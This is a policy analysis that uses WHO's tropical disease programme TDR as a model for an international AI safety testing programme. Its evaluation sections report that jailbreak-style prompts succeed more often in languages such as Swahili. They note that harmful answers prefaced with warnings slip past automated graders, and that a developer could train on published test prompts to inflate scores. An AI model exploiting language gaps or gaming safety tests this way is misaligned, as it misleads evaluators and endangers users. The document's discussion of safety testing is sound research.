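Together, the contributors and the co-sponsors hold a majority, 16 of the 28 seats. Not all the contributors are rich countries; China, India, Mexico and Nigeria have seats because they pay. By a rough count, governments of low- and middle-income countries hold 13 seats and governments of rich countries hold seven, while Panama and Spain share one. Contributing governments that share a seat can take turns, which gives small donors some influence.

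The board was larger in 2008, with 15 developed countries, 15 developing countries and the four agencies. Developing countries held about the same share of seats as they do now. The board was then considering whether to admit non-governmental members. Today's members include two research organisations, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which is a non-profit drug developer, and Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute. The chair has alternated between donors and affected countries, passing from Sweden to Zambia, Luxembourg, Sri Lanka and now the United Kingdom. This looks like a custom, since the written rules only require an election every three years.

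Daar and colleagues listed neutrality among TDR's values. Board members have their own interests: Sweden wants results for its aid money, and Zambia presumably wants some of that money to reach Zambian laboratories. TDR is neutral in the sense that no donor sets the agenda alone, countries with the diseases sit on the board as full members, and scientists review the plans. A donor can still influence the work by tying its money to a particular project.

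### What the Fourth External Review found

The board commissioned the review, but the reviewers still asked whether another organisation could do TDR's job better and what would happen if TDR ceased to exist. They found "immense support" for the programme, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the interviewees included TDR's staff, former directors, board members and former grantees. The interviewees' complaints deserve more weight because people with ties to TDR are less likely to criticise it.

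Daar and colleagues put TDR's status as an intergovernmental body with several co-sponsors at the top of their list of its strengths. They also thought WHO's name gave TDR credibility in endemic countries and helped it gain access to them. A health ministry that would hesitate to let a foreign university run a drug trial may well let WHO run one.

They also concluded that endemic countries could have more say, although developing countries already held half the government seats. A seat gives less influence to a delegate who has nobody at home to help read the meeting papers, and donor governments often have whole departments to do this.

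TDR's relationship with WHO was difficult. The reviewers described TDR as "over-administered and under-managed", and as struggling against both WHO's bureaucracy and its own. Part of the trouble was probably that the board decided TDR's strategy, while the director reported to a senior WHO official, normally an Assistant Director-General, and worked under WHO's administrative rules. The reviewers wanted a detailed agreement with WHO on administration and money, a more senior director, and a board with clear authority over priorities. They also found that TDR made poor use of its co-sponsors' resources, and suggested that it consider adding large global health funders as co-sponsors.

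Robert Ridley, then TDR's director, replied for the programme with two co-authors. TDR agreed to pass authority down to the managers of its research lines, and WHO was already reforming its own administration. But TDR's governing bodies refused to set up regional offices, fearing that these would add bureaucracy and use up money that could go straight to institutions in developing countries. Instead, TDR planned to have different countries host expert groups, to work through the existing offices of WHO and the other co-sponsors, and to recruit people already based at institutions in endemic countries. The refusal left administrative control in Geneva, and it seems a little broader than the proposal, since the reviewers had asked only for small regional teams.

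External reviews have pushed TDR in opposite directions. After the third review, in 1998, TDR expanded its work on new drugs and other products. Eight years later, the fourth reviewers told it to cut that work back sharply because other organisations had taken it up. Ridley and colleagues complain that such a swing puts great pressure on an organisation's staff and plans. An AI programme would probably need more frequent outside reviews, so it might face such swings more often.

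### Who could own and host an AI programme

No UN agency has the standing in AI that WHO has in health. The closest are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the office of the UN's technology envoy. Their heads appear as the joint secretariat in *Setting the Scene*, a UN transcript from the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026.

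The ITU knows technical standards and already runs workshops on testing AI. In July 2026 it also launched a commission that brings together heads of state and executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing and meeting summary (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Those contacts might help researchers get access to models, but they would also make it awkward for the ITU to host people who publish unflattering tests of the same companies' products.

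UNESCO has long experience with science and education, and its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. But the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave the agency at the end of 2026. UNDP already co-sponsors TDR and has offices in most poor countries, so it could give an AI programme the local presence that WHO gives TDR. But it has much less scientific expertise, so a programme there would depend heavily on outside advisers.

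The World Bank has money and close contact with finance ministries, and it has studied one of the gaps that such a programme might fill. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures from the Bank's latest *World Development Report*. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited these figures before the Bridgetown summit, discussed below, and Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports his remarks. The regional development banks for Africa, Asia and the Americas know their governments well, and both the United States and China are members of all three. But these banks mainly lend for development, and a grant for a research group in Dakar would be small and unfamiliar work for them.

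UN agencies may also fight over who gets the programme. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that as donors give less, agencies compete over mandates and lobby governments for wording that favours them. TDR's joint ownership could help, because an agency that owns part of a programme has less reason to undermine it. But TDR's poor use of its co-sponsors' resources suggests that an agency can own part of a programme without doing much for it. An AI programme might do best with UNDP as executing agency, a development bank as co-sponsor, and a written statement of what each owner will contribute.

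### Science and politics on the UN's AI panel

The UN has already designed one scientific body for AI that needed the trust of rival governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research in a yearly report and occasional shorter briefs, but it doesn't fund research. It first met in March 2026, and Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. Its first report, in July, covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

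Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's work, and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any such link. Their opposition looks odd given TDR's history, because TDR's donors themselves wanted a board on which governments would sit.

The difference is easier to understand from what each body does. The panel judges evidence, and a government might try to water down its conclusions. TDR's board mainly decides where money goes. An AI safety programme would both choose projects and publish judgements about particular companies' models. Its board could reasonably vote to test medical chatbots in Swahili, but it should have no power to see or change the results before the researchers publish them.

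The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combines the two roles more closely. Governments help define its questions and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Its reports take six or seven years. The UN's AI panel gave up much of that process to report every year, and Oweke notes that its shorter briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments also failed to agree on detailed working rules and passed a vague resolution instead.

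They agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Any scientific committee for AI safety will face this problem, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. TDR, by contrast, could find experts on sleeping sickness who had no conflict of interest. An AI programme could let company scientists advise on methods but exclude them from decisions about which models to test.

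The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. That is a sensible rule for a body that summarises other people's research, but a testing programme could not stay as far from politics. If it reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to pregnant women, health ministries will treat the finding as a reason not to buy it, whether or not the researchers advise against buying it.

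### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, as 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language article for the news agency Xinhua.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to begin work on a common framework for managing AI risks. His proposals included shared approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that could not otherwise implement the framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) also reports that he proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building. Before the summit, Gill had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Guterres wanted it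 within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press governments for it.

The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It is an appeal to governments, companies, foundations and financial institutions to spend more on helping the Global South build AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and shared regional computing power. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so the Call does not commit any government to pay for anything.

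"AI capacity" is also a broad term. A government could answer the Call by teaching civil servants to use chatbots, or by training programmers who then go to work for an AI company. Neither would produce a group able to test whether a model is safe. A brief from the UN's scientific panel, released the day before the summit, was more specific about what such a group could do. It described the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find where the systems fall short or are unsafe.

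Governments, however, most wanted to build capacity. The organisers of the Geneva dialogue received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. TDR's founders combined research and training in one programme. An AI programme could do the same, so that governments would get research groups and trained people, and the other groups would get the safety research those people did.

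Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. She also said that a country buying an AI system should be able to shut off its access in an emergency. A board like TDR's could help give small states some influence, because Caribbean countries that each contributed a little could share a seat and take turns in it, as India and Thailand can at TDR. An emergency shutoff would need an agreement with the company selling the system, which no research board could impose.

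### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC, a European project on standards in China, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

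| Region, as SESEC groups them | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
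| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

India, Nigeria, the United States and every member of the European Union are missing. SESEC's list shows that ten of WAICO's 29 original signatories were African, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by some participants in the Brookings discussion that WAICO had few African members.

They also thought WAICO was more about appearances than firm commitments, and it is too early to say they were wrong. WAICO had not yet settled its leadership when SESEC described it. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO has 38 founding members and that China became the first member to ratify the agreement in November.

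On paper, WAICO could do some of what TDR does. Its first priority is to build AI capacity in developing countries, partly through training and joint research. It also plans to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. A council of members will make the decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The council can set up working groups, so it could create something like TDR's scientific committees.

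Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. But WAICO would be a poor host for independent safety tests, because China proposed it and houses its headquarters, and Chinese companies build some of the models that need testing. Few people in Washington would believe WAICO researchers who found fault with an American model, and even fewer would believe them if they declared a DeepSeek model safe. People in Beijing would have similar doubts about a programme with its headquarters in California and the US government as its main sponsor.

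### US policy

The US government opposes global governance of AI in principle. At the February 2026 summit in India, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The government gave part of the reason in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, where it objected that many international efforts promote burdensome rules and are increasingly open to influence from the Chinese Communist Party (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

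US officials did, however, take part in the Geneva dialogue at a working level, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also said the White House was open to closer work with other countries on some technology and security problems, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

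The American objection could apply even to a research fund that makes no rules, because governments could make passing its tests a condition for selling AI. American officials would surely notice that. They also object to China's role in such bodies, and a fund with both countries on its board would raise that issue.

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to more than 30 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI. Under the draft, countries that joined a Chinese-led framework would lose their place in the American coalition. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether officials would change it first. China replied that it firmly opposed making countries take sides (王 and 申, 2026, *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗*).

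Such a choice could be awkward for a country like Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Many poorer countries would presumably also like to deal with both powers, and some would hesitate to join even a modest research programme if joining could put their access to American technology at risk.

China says it favours international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That makes China easier to recruit to a UN programme, but doesn't show that it would accept unwelcome findings about Chinese models. The US and China can still agree on narrow matters. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions a limited deal between them on AI incidents, in the same month that Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot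 be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### A parasite has no government behind it

TDR's board includes countries from both camps. China, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan and Zambia belong to WAICO, while Germany, Japan, Panama and South Korea have joined Pax Silica. They can work together on leprosy because none of them loses from a better treatment. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union likewise worked together through WHO to eradicate smallpox.

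Frontier models are made by companies whose governments regard AI as a source of national power. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. Either government may treat a damaging safety report as an attack on its industry, or use a report on the other's models as propaganda. They can also decide who gets access to a model. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

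TDR has some experience with parties that have a stake in its results, because companies make many of the drugs it tests and a bad result can cost them money. Medical researchers deal with this by registering the design of a trial before it starts and publishing the outcome whatever it is. An AI programme could do both. It could also run the same tests on American and Chinese models and publish all the results on the same day, which would make it harder for either government to claim it had been singled out.

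The choice of board members is harder. A board with both powers would best match TDR's idea of neutrality, but US policy makes it unlikely for now. A board with only one would look partisan. That leaves a board with neither, perhaps started by some of the 32 states that by November 2026 had signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, together with countries like Barbados. TDR can manage without the United States, which was not on its board in January 2026, because researchers don't need American permission to study sleeping sickness. But an AI programme without the United States would have no member able to press American developers to cooperate.

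Even a careful programme might look biased. Many strong Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret. The programme would probably find more faults in the Chinese models simply because it could examine them more closely. To be fair, it would have to base any published ranking on tests it could run on all the models, and report separately what it found inside the open ones.

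## Developing tools: from drugs and bednets to AI safety tests

For about two decades, scientific steering committees chose TDR's individual projects. They met once or twice a year and funded the best proposals they received from anywhere in the world. Malaria had three committees, one each for drugs, immunology and field research. Gomes and Kuesel put malaria's share of TDR's budget at 38% for many of those years, or about $9 million.

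### From basic science to products

In its early years, TDR expected the development of a new drug to begin with biologists finding a weak point in a parasite. Chemists would then screen large numbers of compounds for any that attacked it. A drug company would develop the most promising compound, and doctors in an endemic country would test it on patients. If it worked, a national regulator would register it, allowing it to be sold legally, and a health ministry would buy it.

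Reeder and Guth write that within a few years it was clear that basic research would take decades and would not directly improve anyone's health in the meantime. Companies were also less helpful than TDR had hoped. Regulators registered ten drugs for tropical diseases between 1975 and 1990, according to *A Changing Model for Developing Health Products for Poverty-Related Infectious Diseases* (Olliaro, Kuesel and Reeder, 2015). Three of the ten, including the river blindness drug ivermectin, had started out as animal medicines. In the 1990s companies began to leave tropical medicine altogether.

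TDR responded by setting up a unit to develop products itself, with partners where it could find them. It had already developed the malaria drug mefloquine with the US Army and the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, and could copy that success. Olliaro and colleagues say that TDR played a pivotal role in six of the 22 products for neglected diseases that regulators registered, or WHO approved for purchase, between 2000 and 2011. All three authors worked for TDR, so "pivotal" may be generous. But even a smaller but useful role in six of those products would be a lot for a programme with TDR's budget.

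### Insecticide-treated bednets

One of TDR's most successful tools, the insecticide-treated bednet, came from its field research committee, and developing it needed no knowledge of the parasite's chemistry. The committee funded a trial in The Gambia in which young children slept under treated nets. In the results, published in 1991, deaths from malaria fell by 70% and deaths from all causes by 63%.

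Nobody knew whether nets would work as well in places with longer or more intense malaria seasons, so TDR paid for and coordinated large trials in Burkina Faso, Ghana and Kenya. The US government's aid agency paid for another in Kenya. The trial in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, found 33% fewer child deaths and 44% less severe malaria, according to *Trends in bednet ownership and usage*.

Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, later combined five trials with 200,833 participants. Treated nets reduced child deaths by 17% compared with no nets, with a plausible range of 11% to 23%. Each year, 37.8 of every 1,000 children without nets died, and nets reduced that number by 6.4, so about 156 children had to sleep under a net for a year to prevent one death. The pooled effect was only about a quarter the size of the Gambian one, but still large enough to save many lives.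 A 1996 headline in TDR's newsletter put the possible saving at 500,000 African children a year.

Getting nets to people took much longer than testing them. Families had to hang the nets every night, and no part of the health system had the job of persuading them to. Some scientists also worried that nets would keep children from building up natural immunity and merely postpone their deaths. TDR replaced the field committee with a task force on nets, which funded research on longer-lasting nets, insecticide resistance, costs and ways to involve communities. In its research on delivery, TDR found that people preferred coloured nets to the original white ones.

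Even so, *Trends in bednet ownership and usage* cites a model-based estimate that only 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had access to a net in 2004, 13 years after the Gambian results. Mass distribution campaigns helped raise that share to 67% by 2015. In Tanzania, researchers began studying treated nets in 1983, but the national programme began only after 2000 (*Creating an "enabling environment" for taking insecticide treated nets to national scale*).

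The nets seem to have worked outside the trials too. *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs* (Eisele and Steketee, 2011) discusses an analysis of household surveys from several countries, which found that child deaths fell substantially as more families got nets. Surveys cannot rule out other causes, such as better clinics, but the results agreed with predictions based on the trials. In a 2018 update, Cochrane concluded that nets still saved children's lives, although more mosquitoes could now survive the insecticide.

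The trials changed how TDR worked. Until 1992 most of the winning proposals in basic malaria research came from developed countries. From 1993 TDR relied more on task forces, each with a specific question to answer, and much of the malaria money moved to African institutions that could run large trials. But the bednet trials had depended heavily on expatriate scientists, so TDR added doctoral support and mentoring to the task forces' grants.

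### Miltefosine and a test for leishmaniasis

Visceral leishmaniasis is usually fatal without treatment. For more than 60 years doctors treated it with injections of antimony, which is toxic, and by the 1990s the injections were reportedly failing in up to 65% of patients in the Indian state of Bihar. *Towards elimination of visceral leishmaniasis in the Indian subcontinent* (Hirve, Kroeger and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers in the mid-1980s found by luck that miltefosine, an anticancer drug, killed the parasite in the laboratory and also worked in animals when given by mouth. TDR and the manufacturer, Asta Medica, jointly supported clinical trials.

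In the main Indian trial, miltefosine cured 282 of 299 patients, or 94% (*Chemical and Bioassay Techniques to Authenticate Quality of the Anti-Leishmanial Drug Miltefosine*). The comparison drug, amphotericin B, cured 97%, according to *Treatment of Visceral Leishmaniasis*. Miltefosine caused more vomiting but less kidney damage, and patients could take it at home. India registered it in March 2002.

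TDR then supported a trial under more ordinary conditions, with 1,132 outpatients. *Use of Antimony in the Treatment of Leishmaniasis* reports a cure rate of 95% among patients who followed the treatment plan and 82% among everyone who started, including those who dropped out. The course lasted 28 days, which probably explains why some people did not finish it.

India brought miltefosine into its national programme in 2006, and it also became a first-choice treatment in Nepal and Bangladesh. Within a decade its cure rate had fallen to 90%, according to *Safety and efficacy of short course combination regimens*, and women had to use contraception while taking it because it can harm a foetus. A single dose of amphotericin B encased in fat, which TDR had also supported, largely replaced it. Miltefosine also became hard to buy, because production stayed low and prices high even though the manufacturer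 had signed a binding agreement with WHO to keep it affordable.

Doctors also needed a reliable test for the disease, because they could not justify giving a costly and toxic drug on suspicion alone. TDR worked with manufacturers to evaluate a strip test called rK39, which health workers could use in a village. WHO recommended it in 2006, and Bangladesh, India and Nepal adopted it. Several companies then sold their own versions, and there were anecdotal reports of fakes. TDR had nine laboratories compare five commercial brands. All five performed well in the Indian subcontinent but missed more cases in East Africa. A health ministry in Ethiopia that relied on the Indian figures would have trusted the test too much.

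### Why TDR gave its projects away

By 2000 TDR had about 15 product development projects, many of them short of money, according to Ridley and colleagues. Olliaro and colleagues add that TDR was too broad an organisation for this work and lacked flexibility in raising funds and dealing with companies. TDR therefore helped create separate organisations that would only develop products.

Product development partnerships are non-profit bodies that work with outside partners to develop products for neglected diseases. *Product Development Partnerships* notes that they are permanent organisations, unlike a one-off deal between a university and a company, and that they generally manage their projects as private firms do. Public and charitable funders bear part of the cost and risk of development, so the partnership can ask a partner company for a low price in return.

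TDR helped launch the Medicines for Malaria Venture in 1999 and the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND) in 2003. It also assisted with the TB Alliance in 2000 and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which Ridley and colleagues date to 2002. The malaria venture took on five TDR projects, including a children's version of the drug Coartem. DNDi took two combination treatments for malaria, and FIND took projects in tuberculosis and malaria. By 2008 TDR was managing only two significant drug projects and was putting more money into implementation research instead.

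Partnerships of this kind have since developed an oral cure for all stages of sleeping sickness and the first drug approved for highly drug-resistant tuberculosis, according to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*. TDR would probably have achieved less if it had kept its 15 projects, because it had too little money for them, though this is hard to know.

### What an AI programme would develop

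Most of the tools that an AI safety programme might develop resemble something in tropical medicine.

| In tropical medicine | What it does | Counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports from clinics | Show where a disease is occurring | Records of incidents involving AI |
| A diagnostic such as rK39 | Detects a disease without curing it | A safety test in a local language or setting |
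| A drug or a bednet | Treats or prevents the disease | A safeguard, such as a filter added to an open-weight model |
| A trial in ordinary outpatients | Checks a treatment in everyday use | Monitoring of an AI system after a clinic or bank starts using it |

An incident record might give the date, the model and its version, the language, what the user asked and what harm followed. If clinics in several countries used the same form, researchers could see whether similar mistakes recurred. But they couldn't calculate how often mistakes happen from the reports alone. Fifty bad answers from a health chatbot are alarming if 1,000 people used it and much less so if 10 million did, so researchers would also need usage figures, which the company running the chatbot may not want to share.

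A safeguard for an open-weight model is closer to a drug, because a local team can make it and use it without asking the developer. A university in Kampala could retrain a model to answer more carefully in Luganda, or add a filter that passes questions about overdoses to a nurse. These safeguards would help a hospital that wants a safe chatbot, but they would not stop a fraudster from downloading and using the original model.

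The reason to monitor a chatbot in use is much the same as the reason for the miltefosine trial in outpatients, where the cure rate depended heavily on whether people finished their pills. A chatbot that does well on carefully written questions may do worse when a tired nurse types half in English and half in Swahili. The developer may also update the model without telling the clinic. Monitoring would catch some of these problems, but somebody would have to read patients' messages, so the programme would need strict privacy rules.

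TDR's history gives some reason to start AI safety research with tests and monitoring rather than the inner workings of models. TDR spent years studying the biology of the malaria parasite, and bednets then saved more children than anyone expected. But the leishmaniasis drug miltefosine came from laboratory research, and one cheap success does not prove that AI safety has an equivalent of the bednet.

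### How large the language gaps are

In 2025, nine government bodies that test AI, including Kenya's AI Safety Institute, jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on both models. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and would not help anyone planning harm.

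On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Rates were mostly somewhat lower in other languages than in English, by up to about 10–15%. The models did worst on prompts meant to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of those prompts. The two models also differed greatly in Swahili, by up to 31 percentage points in one category.

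The weaknesses extended beyond small languages. Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of digital text, also lagged, and on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few reviewers for most languages, so small differences may mean little.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a smaller test of another open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test used the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Because there were only 75 English requests, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4%, so the gap for any single language is uncertain, though the overall gap is harder to attribute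 to chance.

These rates are far below the 79% that researchers measured for GPT-4 in late 2023. Better safety training probably explains part of the drop, but the studies used different models and methods. The three models in the newer tests all came out in 2024, so the results do not show how large the gap is in the best models of late 2026. The UN panel's brief on capacity, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, still reports that users can get round safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages.

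### What local researchers add

The Llama test took about two hours on an ordinary computer. Software translated the requests and another AI model graded the answers, so anyone in California could run it.

But automated grading misses many unacceptable answers. In the joint test, Japanese reviewers read each model's answers to 400 prompts. They found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, of which the AI grader had missed 40, and 30 from the other, of which it had missed 19. A common reason was that the answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The reviewers could see the grader's verdicts, but any influence this had on them more likely hid disagreements than created them. The grader and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

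Swahili was not among those six, but the Kenyan reviewers still found mistakes that an outsider could easily overlook. The grader did not recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). A question about what to do after someone hacks your online tax account got an answer about how to view transactions, which was not dangerous but was useless to a person losing money.

Local law also matters. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to immigrants from Hong Kong in Canada. They noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because Canadian copyright in his work had expired in 2016.

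Besides translating and grading tests, people in lower-resource countries might know about dangers that nobody elsewhere has thought to test, though there is less evidence for this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three tested safety across languages, and only one of those included risks from an African setting. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for a second joint exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Much other work in African languages adapts English tests. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, but many of its tasks began in English, so a low score may partly reflect a poor fit between the task and the language.

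Kenya's role in the agent exercise was also limited. Singapore and the United Kingdom led it, and according to the published records, a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools. Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Adan and colleagues do not claim that Kenya's limited role caused the scoring errors. Poverty alone does not explain who gets to run the tests, since Canada had a similar role in the exercises.

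In another of the twelve projects, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. African doctors received credit as co-authors for collecting images, but no African institution designed the study or analysed the data. The analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware does not explain why African researchers were left out. TDR had a similar problem with the bednet trials, which took place in Africa but relied on scientists from elsewhere. To gain local knowledge, an AI programme would have to let local groups choose the questions and run the tests.

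### Who acts on a failed test

Before a drug reaches patients, a regulator has to approve it and a health ministry has to decide to buy it, so officials must look at the evidence at both steps. AI has no general equivalent. A developer can put a model online, people in Ghana can start using it that evening, and a research group in Accra may discover months later that it gives dangerous advice in Twi. None of the twelve African projects documents access to a model before its release, so their results arrived after the developer had already decided to release it. UN News (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the companies developing the technology carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

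A safety test has an effect only if somebody acts on its results, just as the rK39 test helped patients only because a treatment was available. People could act on a safety test's results in several ways.

Government purchasing is probably the most promising use for AI safety tests. TDR helped show that nine syphilis tests worked, and WHO put them on its procurement list. Countries could then buy them at reduced prices and use them to screen pregnant women. A joint AI programme could keep a similar list of systems that had passed tests in particular languages and uses. It could also help ministries write contracts that let them retest a system after each update and stop paying if it fails.

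Such a list would have to name the models. Vij and colleagues call their two models A and B and do not say which is which. A ministry choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for a service in Swahili could learn that one was much safer than the other, but not which one. The institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods, so anonymity may have made sense to them. Even a good list would not reach the many people who use a free chatbot on their own phones.

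Regulators could reach some of those people. A health regulator might treat a chatbot that diagnoses illness as a medical device and demand evidence that it works in the languages patients speak. But a regulator in a small market has little bargaining power. A developer may leave rather than pay for extra testing, and users there would then lose the service. Several countries that accepted the same test results would have more bargaining power, and each would pay for less testing.

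**Developers** could add outside tests to the ones they run before release. This is the quickest route, since a company can fix a fault before anyone uses the model, and it costs little once somebody else has written the test. Any developer can use the institutes' test data, which is available through Moonshot, an open-source testing tool. But a developer can also train a model on the published prompts, which would raise its score without making it much safer on other questions. A programme should therefore keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

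But companies have no obligation to listen. Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, published a critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, and proposed alternatives. Adan and colleagues point out that Qhala could not carry out its proposals because it did not control the computing and model access they required.

It is not clear how often outside testing from a lower-resource country has changed a model or a rule. Adan and colleagues recorded who designed, ran and controlled each African project, but their framework does not cover what developers or regulators did with the results. They do document that Kenya's fraud tasks became part of an international exercise, which changed the tests themselves. That is a real but early contribution, more like getting a compound into a trial than getting a drug into clinics. To find out whether testing changes models, somebody would have to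 follow a finding from the tester to the developer and into the next version of the model, much as Hirve and colleagues followed miltefosine into India's national programme.

AI models change quickly, which makes adoption harder. Nine of the ten tropical disease drugs registered between 1975 and 1990 were still in use in 2015, so buyers could rely on a good trial for decades. A test result for an AI model loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model. The test itself can last longer if someone updates the prompts, checks the grading and runs it again on each new release. This is steady product work, which TDR found it was badly suited to do. An AI programme might do better to pay for new tests and leave their upkeep to a specialised non-profit, as TDR did when it passed diagnostic projects to FIND.

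An AI safety programme could also find its users before it builds anything. When TDR and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, began studying combination treatments for malaria in the late 1990s, they involved national malaria programmes early. Olliaro and colleagues consider this essential to the treatments' later adoption. Before a group in Nairobi writes its first test prompt, Kenya's health ministry could agree on what result would stop it from buying a chatbot.

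## How TDR's grants train researchers and build institutions

A group that tests chatbots for Kenya's health ministry year after year needs trained people, jobs to keep them and money for their work. According to Ogundahunsi and colleagues, TDR set aside up to a third of its resources for most of its history to provide these in tropical medicine.

A country can lose a researcher at several points. A student may stay abroad after finishing a degree, come home to a department with no working equipment, or come home to teach all week and never do research again. Over about four decades, TDR created different grants for these problems. The table lists the main ones roughly in the order a researcher or institution might use them, though TDR did not offer them all at the same time.

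| Support | Who applies | How long it lasts | Failure it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research training grant | Young scientists who want a master's degree, a PhD or a short course | The length of the course | Too few trained researchers |
| "Sandwich" PhD | PhD students | The length of the degree, with the research done at home | Students losing touch with their own country |
| Re-entry grant | Scientists going back to their institution within two years of a degree | Two years | New graduates with no money for research |
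| Institution-strengthening grant | An institution or research group | Up to three years | Trained people with nowhere suitable to work |
| Partnership grant | An institution paired with a more experienced one | Up to five years | Scientific isolation |
| Company fellowship | Mid-career researchers and trial staff | Now 6–12 months, then up to a year of support at home | Foreigners leading the trials |
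| Regional training centre | Researchers, health workers and officials | Short courses | Scientists who cannot plan or manage a project |
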